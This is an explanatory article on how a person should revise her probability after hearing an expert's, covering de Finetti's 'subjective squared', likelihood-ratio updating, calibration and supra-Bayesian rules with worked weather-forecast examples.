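# Updating on another person's probability: de Finetti's "subjective squared" and expert opinion as evidence

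## Learning someone else's probability

The problem of updating on another person's probability is how someone should revise their own probability for an event after learning that another person assigns it a different one. It belongs to probability theory and to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief. It comes up whenever people consult forecasters, doctors or other specialists who give probabilities.

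Suppose a woman gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5, and a forecaster she knows slightly tells her that his probability is 0.67. She is the receiver, he is the expert (a label that implies no particular skill), and the number he states is his report. What probability should she now give to rain?

She could stay at 0.5, adopt his 0.67, average the two (0.585 with equal weights), or go past him to, say, 0.8. Any of these can be right, depending on what she thinks of him. If he says 0.67 every day of the year, his saying it today gives her no reason to move. If he knows everything she knows and has also studied a radar picture, and she trusts his reading of it, she might as well take his number. If she thinks he is a fair but erratic judge, a number in between looks sensible. If he is so cautious that he hardly ever goes above 0.6, then 0.67 from him is a strong sign of rain, and she may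 reasonably end up more confident than he is.

So the receiver has to judge another person's judgment, a task that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called "subjective squared". *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) gives the Bayesian answer that other people's probabilities are evidence, and that one should respond to them as one responds to any other evidence.

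### Credence and coherence

A credence is a person's own probability for an event, given what she knows, from 0 (certain it will not happen) to 1 (certain it will). A forecaster's credence in rain describes her opinion, not the atmosphere. The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, doubts that weather forecasting needs a "true" probability of rain. On his view, a forecast of 0.67 is usually better read as an estimate of the event itself, which will be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster and someone who hears her forecast can therefore hold different credences without either having made a measurement error.

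Bayesians require a person's credences to be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The standard illustration uses bets, as in this weather version of an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in a dry day. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to collect $100 whether or not it rains.

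De Finetti called credences incoherent if they expose a person to a sure loss of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that credences that break the laws of probability always allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and that credences that obey those laws never do, given suitable limits on the bets allowed. This may not prove that incoherence is irrational, since an incoherent person who declines to bet loses nothing. Some philosophers prefer to argue from accuracy, because for any incoherent set of credences there is another set that would be closer to the truth however things turned out.

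People easily assign incoherent probabilities. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, imagine a meteorologist who assigns probability 0.4 to rain on the first day, 0.8 to rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 to rain on both days, although the first two figures imply 0.32. They also report a real case in which one of the three wrote down probabilities for the possible causes of another's death, and the numbers added up to 0.95 instead of 1.

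Coherence only concerns how one person's credences fit together. A credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in a dry day is coherent, and so is 0.67 with 0.33. The laws of probability therefore don't favor the forecaster's credences over the receiver's. But they do constrain how she should revise her credence after hearing his, if she already had some opinion about what he was likely to say.

### Conditioning and the odds form

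Under the Bayesian rule for learning, called conditioning, a person who learns E and nothing more changes her probability for A from P(A) to P(A | E), her earlier probability for A on the supposition that E is true. She sets the probability of every possibility that E excludes to 0 and scales up the others in proportion so that they sum to 1.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 1/2 has odds of 1, 2/3 has odds of 2, and 9/10 has odds of 9. In these terms Bayes' theorem becomes a single multiplication:

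P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | not A)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if A is false. Only this ratio affects the update, even if the evidence is improbable either way.

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Good considers a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six has probability 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of loading. A result other than six has probability 2/3 if the die is loaded and 5/6 if it is fair, a ratio of 4/5. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 1/2 that the die is loaded, which is odds of 1. After she sees a six, her odds rise to 2, a credence of about 0.67. If she then sees a four, her odds fall to 1.6, a credence of about 0.62.

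Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), and Good calls the log of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". In the die example, the log-odds start at 0, rise by 0.69 after the six, fall by 0.22 after the four, and end at 0.47. About three throws without a six cancel one six.

Alan Turing used this arithmetic for wartime code-breaking, as his former assistant Good recounts in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). Turing's unit was the deciban, a likelihood ratio of roughly 5/4, so a throw other than a six counts about one deciban against loading. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition could feel. The gap between 0.5 and 0.67 is only about three decibans, so the second decimal place of the answer to the rain case matters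 little.

In that case the evidence E is that the forecaster said 0.67. The receiver starts at 0.5, or odds of 1, so her final odds equal the likelihood ratio she attaches to his report. Suppose she thinks there is a probability of 0.20 that he would say 0.67 if tomorrow is going to be wet. Her final odds then depend on how likely she thinks he was to say it if tomorrow is going to be dry.

| Probability that he says 0.67 if tomorrow is dry | Likelihood ratio | Change in log-odds | Her new credence in rain |
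|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 (she stays) |
| 0.142 | 1.41 | 0.34 | 0.585 (the average) |
| 0.0985 | 2.03 | 0.71 | 0.67 (his number) |
| 0.05 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.8 (beyond him) |

All four answers come from the same rule, applied to different opinions about the forecaster. If the figure in the first column were above 0.20, her probability would fall below 0.5, which is the proper response to someone who tends to get the weather backwards. One row matches the average, but that doesn't justify averaging as a policy. Finding the probabilities to put into the rule is hard. A receiver who knows the forecaster only slightly may have no firm view of what those probabilities are, though the statistician Dennis Lindley devised a model that produces a definite figure for cases like this one.

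The table also makes it seem less strange for the receiver to end up with a more extreme credence than the expert's. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 0.97 confident of a drug dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague for an independent opinion. The colleague is 0.96 confident of the same dosage. The first doctor should become more confident, because a second competent person has reached her conclusion, but averaging would lower her confidence to 0.965. Easwaran and colleagues point out that any report the receiver thinks more probable if A is true than if A is false must raise her credence in A, whatever it was before.

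### What calibration tells the receiver

The receiver might decide how far to trust the forecaster by looking at his record. One forecast is not enough, because if he gives rain a probability of 2/3 and the day stays dry, he has not been refuted. But if he says 2/3 on many days, it should rain on about two thirds of them. A forecaster is calibrated if this holds for every probability he uses, so that over a long series of forecasts, events to which he gives probability q happen in a share q of cases. Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are fairly well calibrated in this sense.

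A forecaster can be calibrated without being an expert. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, consider a forecaster who gives the base rate (the overall share of days on which it rains) as his probability of rain every day. He is calibrated, but "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate.

Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in some town. One forecaster says 0.3 every morning. A second says 0.6 on four days in ten and 0.1 on the other six, and it rains on 60 per cent of the days when he says 0.6 and 10 per cent of the days when he says 0.1. A third says 1 before every wet day and 0 before every dry one. All three are perfectly calibrated. The first forecaster's report has a likelihood ratio of 1, because he says the same thing whether or not it will rain. The second says 0.6 before 80 per cent of wet days and about 23 per cent of dry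 ones, so hearing 0.6 from him multiplies the odds of rain by 3.5, at least for someone who otherwise knows only the base rate. Anyone who hears the third forecaster's report can be certain whether it will rain.

DeGroot and Fienberg call the property that separates these forecasters refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could reproduce the second's pattern of forecasts by randomly altering the first's. The least refined calibrated forecaster always gives the base rate, and the most refined is always certain and always right.

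A forecaster can also be badly calibrated and still be well worth hearing. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, it rains on only half the days when a meteorologist gives a 2/3 probability of rain. A listener who knows this can read his 2/3 as 1/2. In a desert town where it rains on one day in ten, that report would multiply the odds of rain by nine.

In the original case, the receiver needs to know more than that the forecaster is calibrated to decide what to do with 0.67. If two days in three are wet where she lives, he could be perfectly calibrated by saying 0.67 every day. She should ignore that forecast if she already knows the local climate, but she can learn something about the climate from it if she has just moved there. She also cannot rely on his own opinion of his calibration. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome as he goes must be certain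 that he will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad his record so far. Dawid saw this as a difficulty for the theory of coherence. It also means that an outsider is better placed than the forecaster to notice that his 2/3 should be read as 1/2.

### Witnesses, committees and peers

Easwaran and colleagues carefully distinguish this problem from three similar ones. Arguments that work for those problems do not automatically apply to this one.

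The oldest of these problems is how to weigh a witness's report that something did or did not happen, given the witness's reliability. Mathematicians have worked on it for centuries; Condorcet's theorem on the reliability of majority verdicts by juries dates from 1785. Witnesses in these problems answer yes or no, whereas the forecaster states a degree of belief. Treating a witness who is "80 per cent reliable" as a forecaster who says 0.8 is not straightforward, because the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that he says "rain" before 80 per cent of wet days, or that rain follows on 80 per cent of the days when he says it. In the town with 30 per cent rain, a witness who says "rain" before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones is right only about 63 per cent of the time when he says it.

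Aggregation concerns a group that needs a single probability. A committee deciding whether to hold a fête outdoors might settle on 0.585 as its official probability of rain. That number could fairly represent the members even if none of them believes it, and nobody has to change her mind. Writers on aggregation also tend to assume that the members have already explained their reasons to each other and revised their probabilities as far as they wish to. Updating happens earlier, when one person first hears another's probability and has to decide how much weight to give it.

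The philosophical debate on disagreement usually concerns peers in a strict sense, who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it but reach different conclusions. Some philosophers hold that both peers may keep their original view, others that each should move towards the other's. Because the evidence is the same, a person learns from her peer's dissent chiefly that she may have misjudged it. The forecaster in the rain case, however, may well have evidence that the receiver lacks, and then she can learn from his number about the weather as well as about her own reasoning.

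Easwaran and colleagues doubt that "the same evidence" is always a clear idea. They imagine two people trained to tell male chicks from female ones by eye, neither able to say how. Looking at the same chick, one gives 0.7 that it is male and the other 0.9. They may be responding to different features of it, and neither could find out by asking. The updating problem doesn't require the two people to share their evidence or to disagree. If two spectators at a race each give 0.8 to the same horse having won, and neither has yet heard the other, each can still learn something from the other's number.

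## De Finetti on judging the judgments of others

A dispute about forensic experts in court recently revived the phrase "subjective squared." In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, Lund and Iyer (2022) ask what jurors should do with a number that an expert offers as a personal opinion. They quote the 2017 reissue of de Finetti's *Theory of Probability*, which describes the difficulty as "subjective squared: our subjective judgment regarding the subjective judgment of others."

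"Squared" is a figure of speech for one person's probability about another person's stated probability. Suppose again that the receiver gives rain a probability of 0.5. She thinks the forecaster would say 0.67 with probability 0.20 before a wet day and 0.05 before a dry one, so her overall probability that he will say 0.67 is 0.125. That 0.125 is the probability that he will state a particular opinion about rain, not a probability of rain itself. The problem takes this form because of de Finetti's view of what a probability is.

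### No true probability to estimate

If tomorrow had a true probability of rain, say 0.6, a forecast would be a measurement of it. The forecaster's 0.67 would be 0.07 too high, and the receiver's 0.5 would be 0.1 too low. Judging an expert would be like judging a thermometer, and averaging several experts would make sense because, as with repeated measurements, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

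De Finetti rejected this picture. "Objective probability never exists", he wrote in 1931 (quoted in Dawid (2018), *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*). His 1974 preface to *Theory of Probability* makes the claim in capitals, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" (discussed in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*). Berkovitz adds, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, that de Finetti would not allow personal probabilities to be even guesses or hypotheses about objective ones. On this view, the forecaster's 0.67 can be checked only against whether it rains.

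Dawid gives an example of how experts can read the same records correctly and still disagree. He asks for "the probability" that a student called Thomas will fail his statistics exam, given the results of many students in many exams. Suppose Thomas has failed 10 per cent of his other papers, 40 per cent of the other students failed statistics, and the failure rate across all students and papers is 20 per cent. A tutor who goes by Thomas's record says 0.1. Another, who goes by the difficulty of the paper, says 0.4. A colleague who corrects Thomas's record for the difficulty of the paper might say 0.3, which is 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.2. The tutors can disagree because the records don't determine how much weight each rate deserves.

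On this view the expert's credence has no higher standing than the receiver's. De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, sees no difference in kind between a person's probabilities before and after she learns something. Both are her opinions, held at different times with different information. He says much the same about different people's probabilities.

### The expert's opinion as a fact

It is a fact that the forecaster holds the opinion 0.67, and the receiver can be uncertain about that fact, even though the number does not describe a fact about the sky. Berkovitz stresses that de Finetti gave probabilities only to events that someone could verify. Listening to the forecaster would settle a bet on what he will say, but nothing could settle a bet on the true probability of tomorrow's rain, because neither a wet day nor a dry one would reveal it.

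Another person's actual credence is harder to check than his words. De Finetti accepted that opinions are not directly observable and proposed to discover them through people's decisions, such as the bets they will take. On Berkovitz's reading, the bet measures an opinion that already exists and does not define it. De Finetti worried that someone facing a bookmaker might have a motive to hide what he really thinks, and he would have had no reason to worry if the bet defined the opinion.

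De Finetti later preferred a method without a bookmaker, the quadratic or Brier score. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of q receives a penalty of (1−q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. If his credence in rain is 0.67, he expects a penalty of 0.221 for saying 0.67, 0.25 for saying 0.5 and 0.274 for saying 0.9. He minimizes his expected penalty by reporting his credence, so a receiver who knows that the forecaster faces this penalty and cares about it has some reason to take his report as his credence.

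Many forecasters work under other incentives. A forecaster who fears being blamed for rain at a wedding might believe the probability of rain is 0.5 but report 0.67. The receiver can allow for this without working out what he believes. She conditions on his report, using a likelihood ratio that reflects both his candour and his skill.

### Another's credence, one's own and an "unknown probability"

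De Finetti's denial of objective probability rules out some, but not all, probabilities of probabilities. The standard example of what it rules out is a probability assigned to the "unknown constant probability" that statisticians attribute to a repeated event.

Suppose a woman is about to throw a drawing pin many times and doesn't know how often it will land point up. A textbook would say that every throw has the same unknown probability θ of landing point up, that the throws are independent, and that she has a prior distribution over θ. Say her prior gives equal weight to θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. De Finetti would object that she does know her probability for the first throw, which is 0.5, the mean of the two values. The throws are also not independent in her opinion. Her probability that the first two throws both land point up is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, so if the first lands point up, her probability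 for the second rises from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

What she has instead of constancy and independence is an opinion in which order makes no difference. She gives 0.16 to "up, then down" and 0.16 to "down, then up". De Finetti called such opinions exchangeable. His theorem, which Dawid restates, is that any exchangeable opinion about an endless series of yes-or-no events has the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^r (1−θ)^(n−r) dF(θ)

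where r is the number of times the event happens in n trials, and F shows how the person spreads her opinion over the values of θ. The textbook's calculations all survive, but θ no longer has to be a hidden property of the pin. It is a device for describing what she expects of throws that she could watch, and she can think of it as the share that would land point up in a very long series.

This means it sometimes makes sense to say, as people ordinarily do, that experts "estimate the probability". If a man has thrown the pin a thousand times and says 0.79, he is probably reporting a frequency, and she can treat his number as a measurement of something real. Barack Obama's remark about Osama bin Laden, quoted by Dawid, that "this was still a 55/45 situation" was not based on any such series. Anyone who heard it learned something about Obama's state of mind, and perhaps, through that, about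 the intelligence he had seen.

If de Finetti is right, a person cannot be uncertain about her own current credence. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), he describes prior probabilities as expressions of one's own belief, "which cannot be unknown to oneself". A woman whose credence in rain is 0.5 would therefore give probability 1 to her credence being 0.5. That probability makes sense, unlike a probability about the true probability of rain, but it is trivial. She can still be uncertain about what her credence will be tomorrow, after she has seen the sky.

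De Finetti was describing an ideal reasoner, and "cannot be unknown" is too strong for real people. Berkovitz points out that people often have no opinion on a question until someone invites them to bet on it. The statistician who wrote down probabilities for the causes of a death and found that they added up to 0.95 had misread at least one of his credences, or perhaps had never quite formed it.

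Neither argument affects a probability about another person's credence. The forecaster's opinion exists, so the objection to unknown probabilities doesn't apply. The receiver has no privileged access to that opinion, so she can't claim to know it already. De Finetti can therefore accept "subjective squared" probabilities while rejecting an unknown probability of rain.

### Whether the squaring ever stops

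If the receiver needs a probability for what the forecaster will say, she may seem to need a probability for that probability, and so on without end, in which case she could never begin to update.

De Finetti's remark about one's own belief offers an answer, although he was writing about the priors in Bayes' theorem. The receiver first considers the rain and then the forecaster's opinion, and she knows neither. The next step would be her own opinion of the forecaster, which she is supposed to know already. So the series ends after two steps, at least for someone who knows what she believes.

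A receiver who is unsure of her own probabilities can average them. Suppose she can't decide whether the probability that the expert would say 0.67 before a wet day is 0.15 or 0.25, and gives the two figures equal weight. She should then use 0.20, and her update on his report will be the same as if she had been certain of 0.20. If she is also unsure of the weights, she can average over those in the same way. She still has to judge what weights to settle on eventually, but another layer of doubt doesn't change the method for updating on a single report.

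Her hesitation between 0.15 and 0.25 can matter over many reports. It is probably uncertainty about the forecaster, such as whether he is timid or bold, rather than about her own probability. She would gradually learn from his record which he is, just as the first throw of the pin changed what she expected of the second.

There might also be a regress between the two people. He may adjust his number because he thinks she distrusts him, she may suspect that he does so, and he may have foreseen her suspicion. For a single report, she doesn't need to follow this chain to its end. She only needs to judge how probable that number was in each kind of weather, however he chose it. If she tells him her new credence and he revises his, each reply is new evidence for the person who hears it.

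### Why listen to anyone else

A more serious objection is that de Finetti leaves the receiver no reason to listen to the forecaster. If 0.67 is only the forecaster's opinion, and no fact could show it wrong, it might seem to deserve no more attention than his taste in music.

But a thing can be evidence of rain without being correct or incorrect. If someone's old knee injury aches more often before wet days than before dry ones, the ache is evidence of rain. The forecaster's opinion can be evidence in the same way, and it is usually better evidence because it depends on things he has seen. In another passage Dawid quotes, de Finetti wrote in 1974 that every probability evaluation has an objective component, the known data and facts, and a subjective component, the person's opinion about unknown facts based on them. The receiver may lack the forecaster's data, but his probability gives her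 some information about them, mixed with the effects of his way of judging.

The receiver can also look at how the forecaster's earlier forecasts turned out. In 1962 de Finetti had "no difficulty" in admitting that a comparison between probabilities and actual events "may be an element influencing my further judgment". This is compatible with his view that no fact can prove or disprove a belief. The record doesn't refute any single forecast, but it is still a fact about the forecaster, and the receiver may use it to decide how much weight to give his next 0.67.

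This gives her a reason to listen if she already thinks that his opinions or his record have something to do with the weather, but it doesn't oblige her to think so. If she has always regarded every forecaster's record as irrelevant to his next forecast, she can ignore them all and remain coherent. Berkovitz quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's complaint that a theory like de Finetti's permits states of mind "that we would normally call crazy", which might include hers.

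Berkovitz answers that de Finetti asked for much more than coherence. Probabilities should also come from rigorous inductive reasoning that takes account of all the available information. The fifth chapter of *Theory of Probability*, which appears online as O'Reilly's *The Evaluation of Probabilities*, supports this reading. In it, de Finetti tells readers that they are completely free in their evaluations but responsible for them, and he warns them against superficiality. Where most people accept some evaluation, he suggests weighing the reasons behind it. A woman who dismissed all forecasters would be ignoring this sensible advice, but no theorem shows that she is mistaken.

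Believing in true probabilities would not help much here. Even if there were a true probability of rain tomorrow, the receiver would have to decide how good the forecaster was at finding it, and someone determined to think the forecaster useless could still do so. Under an objective theory, that person might be wrong about something, but everyone else would still have to judge the forecaster.

### Differing opinions in the Berkeley paper

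De Finetti's fullest discussion of disagreement in the 1951 paper, which he wrote for a symposium in Berkeley, concerns people who have to act together. He was trying to reconcile two schools of statistics. Bayesians started from prior probabilities and struggled to justify them. Jerzy Neyman and his followers looked for rules whose error rates would hold whatever the values of the unknown quantities. De Finetti thought both approaches were useful. In his view, Bayes' rule was right for one person, or for several who shared an opinion, while Neyman's kind of theory could serve people whose opinions differed. He proposed calling the problems of this second group "multisubjective" instead of "nonsubjective", the term others had used.

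In his illustration, n people with different priors compare two decision rules. Each uses her own prior to calculate the loss she expects under each rule. One rule is better for the group if every member expects a smaller loss from it, and the group looks for a rule that no other rule beats in this sense. Suppose the receiver, who gives rain a probability of 0.5, and the forecaster, who gives it 0.67, are organising a fête together. Holding it indoors costs £30 whatever the weather, and holding it outdoors costs £100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She expects to lose £50 outdoors and he expects to lose £67, so both prefer to hold it indoors. Neither has to change an opinion or ask what the other's is based on.

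De Finetti also expected differences of opinion to shrink as experience grew, under mild restrictions on what people believed at the start. In the loaded die example, suppose one person gives probability 0.5 to the die being loaded and another gives 0.1, and they watch the same throws until the results favour loading by a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The first person's odds of 1 become 1,000, and the second's odds of 1/9 become about 111. Their credences are now 0.999 and 0.991, so the gap has fallen from 0.4 to less than 0.01, although the ratio between their odds is still nine to one. Their credences converge because they agree about how probable each throw is with a loaded die and with a fair one, and because neither started at 0 or 1.

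They converge by watching the same die, without treating each other's opinions as evidence. The receiver in the rain case can't rely on this, because the forecaster may have studied a radar picture she hasn't seen, and the two of them have little time to build up shared experience before tomorrow. His 0.67 may be all she ever learns about the picture, and she can't use it without some opinion about how he turns radar pictures into probabilities.

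De Finetti offered no default opinion for people who lack one. The statistician Maurice Kendall had suggested that in the rare case where someone knows nothing about the prior probabilities, she should treat all the possibilities as equally probable. De Finetti replied that this is as definite an opinion as any other, and that being ignorant of the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees. Likewise, if a receiver who has never heard of the forecaster treats every habit he might have as equally probable, she has formed a view of him, and French's later formula for updating on an expert's report will turn that view into a new probability of rain.

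## The expert's report as data: French and the general Bayesian rule

An expert's number can enter a calculation in two ways. The receiver can treat the forecaster's 0.67 as a probability and do arithmetic on it, for example by averaging it with her own 0.5. Or she can treat it as data, much as she would a barometer reading, and consider how probable it was that he would say it. The statistician Simon French, in *Expert Judgement*, a set of lecture slides, gives the Bayesian rule for the second approach. For one expert and one event A, its odds form is

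P(A | q) / P(not A | q) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(q | A) / P(q | not A)]

where q after or before the bar stands for the fact that the expert reported the number q. This is Bayes' theorem with the report as the evidence.

French marks every probability in his version of the rule with a subscript for the decision maker, because all of them are hers. The expert's number only labels what she has heard, and she doesn't use it in the arithmetic. Her calculation would be the same if the expert held up a red card instead of saying 0.8 and a green card instead of saying 0.2. So 0.8 is a stronger sign of rain than 0.5 only if she assigns it a higher likelihood ratio.

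The expert sees his number as a reflection of the information he has, while the receiver treats the number itself as a piece of information. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, a survey of the field, credits this distinction to the decision analyst Peter Morris.

### What the receiver has to supply

The prior odds come from her credence just before the forecaster spoke. For the likelihood ratio, she has to judge how probable it is that he would say 0.67 if tomorrow will be wet, and how probable it is if tomorrow will be dry. To judge the first probability, she can use a device of Morris's, described by Valsecchi. She imagines that an honest clairvoyant, whom the forecaster has not met, tells her that A will happen, so she is sure that tomorrow will be wet. She then judges how likely the forecaster is to say 0.67. For the second probability, she imagines the clairvoyant telling her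 that tomorrow will be dry.

Her probability that he will say 0.8 if it rains need not be close to 0.8. The two likelihoods, one for rain and one for dry weather, need not add up to 1, because she judges them on different suppositions. Under each supposition, her probabilities for all the things he might say must add up to 1.

A likelihood such as 0.20 combines several judgments. According to French, Hanea and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, it must account for how well the expert puts his uncertainty into numbers, for conflicts of interest, and for any correlation between his judgment and the receiver's. With several experts, the receiver must also consider the training and knowledge they share. *Agreement and Compatibility in Wigner's Friend Paradox* (2026), a quantum physics paper that uses the same rule, calls the likelihood introspective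 because it depends on how reliable, accurate or biased one person believes another to be.

### A forecaster with three answers

Suppose the forecaster only says 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the receiver thinks he is gloomy. She thinks he says 0.8 before four in five wet days and one in five dry days. The table gives her likelihoods for each report and the credence in rain she would reach from three different priors.

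| He says | Probability if wet | Probability if dry | Likelihood ratio | New credence, from 0.1 | From 0.4 | From 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1/6 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

An expert's report of 0.8 multiplies the odds of rain by four for anyone who shares these likelihoods. A probability of 0.4 rises by 0.33, 0.1 by 0.21, and 0.9 by only 0.07, although each moves by 1.39 on the log-odds scale. The report doesn't bring the three people into agreement, because the most confident person's odds are 81 times the least confident person's both before and after it.

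People who disagree about the forecaster can move in opposite directions on the same report. Suppose a neighbour, also at 0.4, thinks the forecaster is timid and says 0.5 before 30 per cent of wet days but only 10 per cent of dry ones. When the forecaster says 0.5, the neighbour's odds triple and his credence rises to 0.67, while the receiver's drops to 0.17. Both have conditioned correctly. A long record of forecasts might settle which of them is right about him, but this one report can't.

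The receiver drops from 0.4 to 0.17 on hearing 0.5, even though 0.5 is higher than 0.4, because she treats the expert's report as data and not as a rival estimate to move towards. Its effect on her depends on what else he might have said. He readily says 0.8 when rain is coming, so when he says only 0.5 he has probably seen no strong sign of rain. For the same reason, someone at 0.9 who hears him say 0.8 goes up to 0.97.

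This can happen with a well-calibrated forecaster too. Suppose it rains on 40 per cent of days in a town, and a calibrated forecaster gives a 0.2 probability of rain. That is below the base rate, so his evidence favours a dry day, with a likelihood ratio for rain of 0.25 / 0.667, or 0.375. Suppose also that the receiver already puts the probability of rain at 0.1 because of evidence he hasn't seen, and that her evidence and his are independent given whether it rains. Her odds of rain then fall from 1/9 to 1/24, and her credence to 0.04, because his forecast gives her a second, separate reason to expect a dry day.

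A forecaster who picks among his three numbers at random is unpredictable, but he is as useless to her as one who says 0.8 every day. If the man who always says 0.8 suddenly said 0.2, she couldn't use the rule to update, because she gave that report probability 0 in both kinds of weather and the ratio is 0/0. She can avoid this by keeping a little probability for reports that an expert seems certain never to make.

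Valsecchi writes that a receiver who believes an expert to be highly incompetent will more or less keep her prior. This is true if the expert's reports have no connection with the weather, but not if he reliably gets the weather backwards. Suppose her prior for rain is 0.4, and he says 0.8 before 10 per cent of wet days and 70 per cent of dry ones, and 0.2 before 70 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry ones. When he says 0.8, her credence in rain falls to 0.09, and when he says 0.2, it rises to 0.82. He is as useful as a forecaster with the opposite habits, provided she knows which kind he is. If she thinks he is equally likely to be either, the averaged likelihoods of each report are the same for wet and dry days, so her credence stays at 0.4. She would learn something about which kind he is the next day, when she saw whether it had rained.

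Experts can also become uninformative because nobody listens. Economists who model advice as a game assume that the expert chooses his message based on how he expects the receiver to respond. Valsecchi describes a well-known result by Crawford and Sobel that such a game always has an equilibrium in which the receiver treats every message as meaningless. The expert then has no reason to choose his message carefully, so the receiver is right to ignore it. The Bayesian rule still applies, but the receiver can't work out her likelihoods without considering how the expert expects her to respond.

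### Why she cannot expect to be persuaded

Before the forecaster speaks, the receiver can work out how probable each report is. If she starts at 0.4, she gives his saying 0.8 a probability of 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.20, which is 0.44. The figures for 0.5 and 0.2 are 0.36 and 0.20. She also knows from the table where each report would take her. Weighting each possible new credence by the probability of the report that leads to it gives

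0.44 × 0.727 + 0.36 × 0.167 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.32 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.40

which is where she began. This is true for any expert and any likelihoods. The probability of a report times the probability of A given that report is the probability that both occur, and adding these up over all the reports he might make gives the probability of A:

Σ P(q) × P(A | q) = Σ P(A and q) = P(A)

If she expected, on average, to be more confident of rain after hearing the forecaster, she would already have grounds to be more confident now. She may think he will probably raise her credence, but then she must expect a fall larger than that rise if he doesn't. It is incoherent for her to plan to raise her credence if he agrees with her and leave it unchanged if he disagrees.

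This gives her a quick check on any policy for handling his reports. Suppose she has the opinions in the table and plans to adopt whatever he says. The average of the reports she expects is 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2, or about 0.57. Her current probability is 0.4, so the plan is incoherent. Splitting the difference with him would also be incoherent, because she would expect to end up at about 0.49.

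Genest and Schervish (1985), whose result Valsecchi reports, considered a receiver who has not worked out all her likelihoods but does have a prior and an expected report, m. They found that a formula of the form

new credence = P(A) + λ(q − m)

is coherent whatever the rest of her opinions about his reports. The term in brackets averages to zero, so her expected new credence is her prior. Here she compares his number with the number she expected from him, and her own credence doesn't enter the comparison. With m at 0.57 and λ at 0.5, a report of 0.5 would take her from 0.4 down to about 0.36. The fall is much smaller than the one in the table, because this formula makes her credence change in a straight line with his number and the table's likelihoods do not.

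Consulting someone can be worthwhile even if she expects her credence to stay the same on average, because she also expects it to move towards the truth. She just doesn't know in which direction that is. The likelihoods in the table imply that her credence will rise to 0.61 on average if tomorrow is going to be wet, and fall to 0.26 on average if it is going to be dry.

She can also work out how much the forecaster's opinion is worth to her. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, includes the economic worth of an expert among the problems for a Bayesian theory, and the fête is a simple example, with the same costs as before (£30 indoors, £100 outdoors if it rains). At 0.4 she expects to lose £40 outdoors, so she books the hall and loses £30. If she hears the forecaster first, she will hold the fête outdoors when he says 0.2 or 0.5, with expected losses of £10 and £16.67, and indoors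 when he says 0.8. Her expected loss falls to £21.20, so she should pay up to £8.80 for his opinion. A forecaster who was always certain and always right would be worth £18 to her. One who said 0.8 every day would be worth nothing, because his reports could not change her plans.

### From Winkler to French

The statistical literature on consulting experts began with a slightly different problem. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, imagined a decision maker who knows little about some quantity and asks several experts for their probability distributions. The decision maker must then combine these into one distribution for use in a Bayesian analysis. Winkler compared several ways of doing this, including mathematical formulas and group discussion.

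Morris studied how a decision maker could incorporate an expert's opinion into her own. He presented his theory as the first on the subject "wholly consistent with the Bayesian or subjectivist view of probability". He compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment, because the decision maker doesn't know the result beforehand, has opinions about what it might be, and conditions on it when it arrives. In a 1977 sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments*, he used the same framework to derive a rule for multiplying probabilities.

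People who condition on experts' opinions in this way are now called supra-Bayesians. Easwaran and colleagues trace the name to Keeney and Raiffa (1976) and the idea to Winkler and Morris. In their account, the members of a group report their opinions to a hypothetical supra-Bayesian, whose resulting credence represents the group's. The term is now also used for real people. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies it to any decision maker who learns from experts, and adds that such a person must first form beliefs about what the experts will say given the true value of the unknown quantity.

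French published "Updating of belief in the light of someone else's opinion" in 1980. French and colleagues cite it for the correlation between the receiver's own judgments and the expert's. The extreme case, which Valsecchi mentions in connection with French, is the "ultimate yes-man", who repeats the receiver's opinions back to her, with the danger that she changes her mind on hearing them.

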